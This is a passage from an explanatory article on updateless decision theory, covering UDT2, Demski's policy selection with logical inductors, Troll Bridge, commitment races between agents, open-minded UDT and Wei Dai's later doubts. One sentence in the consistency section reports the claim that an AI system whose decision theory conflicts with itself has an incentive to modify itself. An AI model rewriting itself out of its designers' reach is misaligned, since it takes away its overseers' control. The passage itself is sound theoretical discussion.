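In the last row the agent refuses to pay, even though it has ignored everything it observed. It pays only if it chooses its policy while e is still above 1/101, or about 1%.

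Researchers call an agent logically updateless if it also ignores results like this when it chooses a policy. A comment on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* describes such an agent as committing to a policy "early in logical time", so that even a predictor with little computing power can tell what it will do. Logical time orders events by how much computation has taken place. No agent can ignore all its calculations, because it has to calculate something to compare policies, so it needs some way to decide which results it may use.

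### Losing by thinking too long

A mugger who bets on digits of π is an unlikely case, but the same difficulty arises whenever an agent can out-think its predictor. Dai credits Drescher with a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". In it, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's calculation and learn the prediction. The predictor can't run the agent, but it has stronger axioms and can prove what the agent will do.

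Suppose the agent learns the forecast before choosing, by running the predictor itself. It then treats the forecast as fixed, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast is. The predictor can prove that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the predictor would have treated the forecast as depending on its own choice and received $1,000,000. Choosing a policy before looking at its input doesn't help the stronger agent, because it computed the forecast and didn't observe anything it could have ignored.

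Dai had noticed a similar problem with two UDT agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a January 2011 message, which he reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he gave agent A 10¹⁰⁰ computation steps and agent B vastly more. While B works out the consequences of each option, it is likely to simulate A and learn A's choice. B then defects, since defecting is better against any fixed choice.

An agent sometimes does better by thinking longer. In another of Dai's examples, Omega spends 10¹⁰⁰ steps predicting which of a million boxes the agent will choose, then puts $1 million in every box except that one. The agent has slightly more time than Omega had. It should try to be hard to predict, because a quick, simple choice would probably lead it to the empty box. Dai concluded that an agent's surroundings can depend on many features of its computation besides the final output.

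### UDT2

Dai's response was UDT2, in which the agent chooses which program to become and how long to think before becoming it. At regular intervals, it stops its mathematical intuition and asks what would follow from becoming each possible program now. One of these programs is "think for another period and ask again".

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A could turn into a program K that simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both become K within a time limit. If B simulates A, it learns that A will defect unless B also becomes K in time, which gives B a reason to become K. Dai thought the approach also solved Drescher's problem and the numbered copies. The solution for the copies requires each agent to expect that if it becomes the program "A on input 1, B on input 2", the other will probably do the same.

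Dai said that a more precise formulation was "not entirely clear yet", and when he reposted the idea, he added that he was "not very happy with it".

### Choosing a policy early

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) turns a similar idea into a definite procedure. The agent has a logical inductor, whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve as it runs, and uses its beliefs at an early stage m and a much later stage n. Demski suggests, for example, making m the logarithm of n, so with base 2, m is about 20 when n is a million.

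1. The agent runs the inductor to stage m.
2. It uses these rough beliefs to estimate the expected utility of each available policy. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs at stage n as its input and returns an act.
3. It selects the policy with the highest estimate. Occasionally it selects one at random instead, so that it can learn what untried policies lead to.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage n, gives the resulting beliefs to the policy and performs the act that the policy returns.

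The agent still learns everything it can by stage n. Its early beliefs only determine how it responds to what it learns later. In the mugging, the agent can't yet compute the digit at stage m, so it gives odd and even equal weight and chooses a policy of paying if the digit is odd. At stage n it computes the digit, finds that it is odd and pays.

In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the predictor has time to run the inductor only to some stage between m and n. If m is early enough, the predictor can work out which policy the agent selected, so the agent does best with a policy that predictably takes one box. The best policy also depends on how the predictor fills the box. If the predictor puts in the million whenever the agent's chance of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent can take both boxes almost 5% of the time and average nearly $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an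 amount proportional to that chance, the agent should always take one box.

Demski's agent also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. In another of his examples, a creator runs an agent only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If it doesn't yet know at stage m whether it exists, it selects a policy of planting. The method may fail if the agent can infer its own existence from its starting information.

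#### The troll bridge

Demski thought his method failed on a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put. If the agent crosses as part of a random trial, and only then, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. Crossing deliberately is therefore safe, so the agent should cross.

But suppose the agent had a proof that crossing leads to a payoff of 0. It would then never select crossing as its best policy, so it would cross only on a random trial. In that case the troll would destroy the bridge and the payoff would be 0. So if the claim is provable, it is true. The logician Martin Löb showed that if a suitable proof system can prove that a claim is true if provable, it can also prove the claim itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0 and stays put, except on random trials.

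A smaller m only delays the problem, because the agent eventually finds the proof as long as m keeps growing with n. Demski said he hadn't checked the argument in detail. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that it worked and suggested testing it on an inductor whose initial beliefs strongly favored crossing.

### Where to stop

Even when the method works, someone has to choose m. If the agent selects its policy too late, it may already know the digit or the forecast. If it selects too early, its beliefs may be too poor to tell a good policy from a bad one. Logical inductors become reliable only in the long run, and there is essentially no guarantee about the quality of their early beliefs.

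The right stage also varies from problem to problem. An agent that knows little enough to pay a mugger who uses the trillionth digit of π may still know the tenth digit, and would then refuse a mugger who used that one. If m grows more slowly, the agent pays in more of these cases, but it takes longer to arrive at sensible policies and must take "crazier possibilities" seriously until then. Demski called the method "just a dirty trick" because it offers no principled way to choose the stage.

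A reader later suggested adding a stage in between, so that the agent would use its earliest beliefs only to decide how to use somewhat better ones. Martín Soto, who studies updatelessness, replied that extra stages provide more protection against learning too much, but also create more opportunities for harm from very poor early beliefs. To choose the ideal stopping point, an agent would already have to know which information it should ignore, and it could learn that only by thinking or by having a lucky prior. UDT1.01's rule of consulting the beliefs of particular earlier selves is another attempt to address this difficulty.

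### Races to commit

When several updateless agents interact, each has a reason to stop even sooner. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is worst for both. One commenter on Demski's 2019 post imagined playing against a UDT agent powerful enough to simulate him. He would go straight, because the agent would discover this and swerve. The agent loses because it learns his choice and treats it as fixed.

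In the game of Chicken, a logically updateless agent could commit to going straight before working out what its opponent will do. This helps against an updateful opponent, who sees the commitment and swerves. But two updateless agents each want to commit first, which Demski describes as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each has to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing an act, and has less time and information to do it. They also can't count on sharing a prior, because they are ignoring what they have learned from living in the same world.

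Soto develops this objection in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns about others can respond well to them, but they may be able to exploit that dependence. Each agent has to use its own prior to decide how much dependence to allow, and agents with different priors may make incompatible commitments.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that updateless agents don't need to avoid information, because they react to whatever they learn as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the problem remained, because the earlier self still has to decide how to react before it knows what the other agents are like. He also doubted that greater intelligence would make coordination easy. Improving at Go makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself, and agents that get better at cooperating may also get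 better at exploiting each other.

#### Updating on calculations only

Another commenter proposed that agents should ignore their observations but always use their calculations. Such agents never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which limits the races. The commenter accepted that these agents would refuse to pay the mugger who uses a digit of π, but thought such muggings would be rare. The rule would also lose in the "agent simulates predictor" problem, because an agent that works out the forecast takes both boxes.

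Soto replied that philosophers such as W. V. O. Quine have questioned whether there is a sharp line between facts known by reasoning alone and facts known by experience, though he allowed that this might not matter in practice. He was more worried that other agents wouldn't follow the rule, since an agent that always uses its calculations may be at a disadvantage against one that committed first. Demski had reached a position similar to the commenter's in 2019, with some discomfort. It still seemed right to him to ignore observations but not calculations, though he suspected that there was no clean division between the two kinds of uncertainty.

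#### Letting the prior change

LessWrong's page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes a compromise. UDT works well in clearly defined problems to which the prior gives high probability, but in some senses it never learns. An open-minded agent may revise some of the probabilities it uses to evaluate policies, without fully updating on everything it finds out. For example, it might start accounting for a possibility it had never considered.

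It is hard to say which discoveries should change the prior. In a discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski considers the mugging with a digit of π. He would expect an agent in the imaginary case where the digit is even to discover eventually that it is even, just as the real agent discovers that it is odd. If so, computing an odd digit needn't show a flaw in a prior that allowed for both. He isn't sure how to treat this case, and suggests that the agent-simulates-predictor and transparent-boxes problems might be better tests.

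Soto objected that an open-minded agent can still lose to an opponent that exploits its openness. A defender of the approach answered that if the agent knows of a specific danger like this, it can stop revising by following its own rule, and that if it knows of none, it has no reason to expect staying open to do more harm than good.

### The case from consistency

The usual argument for being updateless, despite these difficulties, is that CDT and EDT agents are inconsistent, since they refuse to pay a mugger they would have agreed to pay beforehand. According to LessWrong's page on UDT, an AI system with this conflict has an incentive to modify itself, which could be dangerous. Demski and colleagues study when agents keep their properties over time for the same reason.

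One commenter on Soto's post objected that an agent can be consistent without paying. Philosophers call an agent sophisticated if it predicts what it will do later and plans accordingly. A sophisticated agent knows it will refuse to pay if the coin lands tails, so it never plans to pay and never abandons a plan. On the rival view, resolute choice, an agent should carry out the plan it made earlier.

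Dai replied that sophistication still seems to lack something. A sophisticated agent that could rewrite itself before learning how the coin landed would become one that pays, so it would not choose to keep its own decision theory. The commenter compared this to what philosophers call self-recommendation, which a theory has if it counts itself among the theories one may choose. He agreed that sophistication might be self-undermining, though he thought this depended on the definition.

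That is a better argument than the appeal to consistency alone, but it applies only to an agent that can anticipate the problem. It gives an agent no reason to pay if the agent first hears of the game when Omega asks for the money.

### Four reasons to act as if updateless

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) is about what could persuade someone who isn't already updateless to act as UDT recommends. The answer affects whether they should pay if they have known the unfavorable fact from the start, and whether the argument extends to mathematical facts.

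| Reason for paying | If the agent always knew how the coin landed | If a digit of π replaces the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The agent committed itself earlier | No reason to pay | Pays if it committed before learning the digit |
| It cares about the world where the coin landed the other way | Pays | No reason to pay, unless it cares about impossible worlds |
| It might be Omega's simulation | Pays | Unclear |
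| It rejects the other theories and adopts UDT directly | Pays under a suitable prior | Depends on a prior that still needs a justification |

How much an agent gains from an earlier commitment also depends on the theory it held at the time. Suppose Omega made its prediction before the agent committed to acting updatelessly. An agent that made the commitment for causal reasons refuses to pay, because the commitment can't have affected the prediction. One that made it for evidential reasons may still pay, because the commitment is evidence of what Omega predicted.

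An agent that reasons causally and wants paperclips might pay Omega because it could be a simulation that can earn money for a real paperclip maker. But Omega could predict the same algorithm by simulating a version that wants staplers. That version wouldn't care about helping the paperclip maker, so the agent has less reason to pay.

The post finds no compelling reason to ignore a mathematical fact that an agent has known from the start. An agent that already knows the digit is odd can argue that Omega's payment was never possible, so refusing wins. One comment introduces a third agent, which doesn't know the digit and so has good reason to care about the case where it is even. The agent that knows the digit is odd can value cooperating with this ignorant agent. This explains how an impossible case could matter indirectly, but it persuades only someone who already wants to cooperate with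 an agent that knows less.

### Dai's doubts

Dai no longer presents UDT as a solution. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he says he is "really not sure" that it is on the right track. He thinks MIRI might have interested more philosophers by showing how many new problems this line of work had uncovered, instead of presenting FDT as a clear advance. Besides commitment races and the choice between conditioning and counterfactuals, his list includes these problems:

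- People seem to have goals that refer to themselves, such as their own survival, which UDT's utility function can't represent.
- UDT treats disagreements about how to reason about one's own location as differences in preferences. Dai asks whether that is right, and where such preferences would come from.
- UDT agents reason about their own source code and inputs. People have no access to theirs, so it is unclear how they could work out which other decisions are linked to their own.
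- A few CDT agents can do better than everyone else in a population of TDT or UDT agents.

The last problem extends the case of the CDT program submitted to play against TDT programs. The TDT or UDT agents cooperate because they usually meet each other, and the few CDT agents take advantage of them. A defender of UDT can correctly answer that the CDT agents do well only because they are rare and unrecognized. CDT agents who met only each other would all defect and do worse, but that gives an individual CDT agent no reason to change.

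A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* replies that self-regarding goals cause trouble for every decision rule, and that he doesn't have them. This reply works for agents with impartial goals, including any AI system built to have them, but it leaves open what people who care especially about themselves should do.

Dai wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the problems on his list. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory.

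### Commitments or rational choices?

The 2026 "commitment theory" proposal is meant to keep the recommendations without the claim that following them is rational at the moment of action. A person makes one general commitment now, to act in future as they would have wanted to commit to acting. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and takes the box with the bomb, while admitting that breaking the commitment would now be better for them.

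This is easier for a causal theorist to accept, but a commitment made today can't affect forecasts that already exist. According to the proposal, hardly anyone has been predicted accurately enough for those forecasts to matter. That may well be true of ordinary people, but it doesn't help in a thought experiment that stipulates an early and accurate forecast, where an FDT agent still takes one box. A causal theorist may also ask why anyone should keep the commitment once breaking it is better. Unless making the commitment changes a person's motives or limits their options, they can abandon it.

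Others think the two sides are answering different questions. According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, decision theorists have long accepted that it can be better to be irrational. In his example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes the blackmail, they both suffer, so the rational response is to pay, and Stormy knows it. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. On this view, CDT identifies the rational act, while updateless theories describe a useful disposition. MacAskill's critique of FDT accommodated both with "global CDT", which judges rules and dispositions, as well as acts, by what they cause.

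Yudkowsky doesn't accept this division. In his reply to Soto, he wrote that an updateless mind "denies that this was ever the principle of rational choice", where "this" means doing what is best in the branch one happens to be in. Although philosophers have distinguished two questions, an agent facing Omega still has to either pay or refuse.

People who design AI systems have a further reason to resist the division, because the rule they write determines both the system's disposition and its acts. But asking which agent to build doesn't justify every updateless recommendation. A designer who doesn't know the trillionth digit of π has reason to build an agent that will pay $100 if the digit is odd. A designer who already knows the digit is odd would expect that agent to lose the money for nothing.
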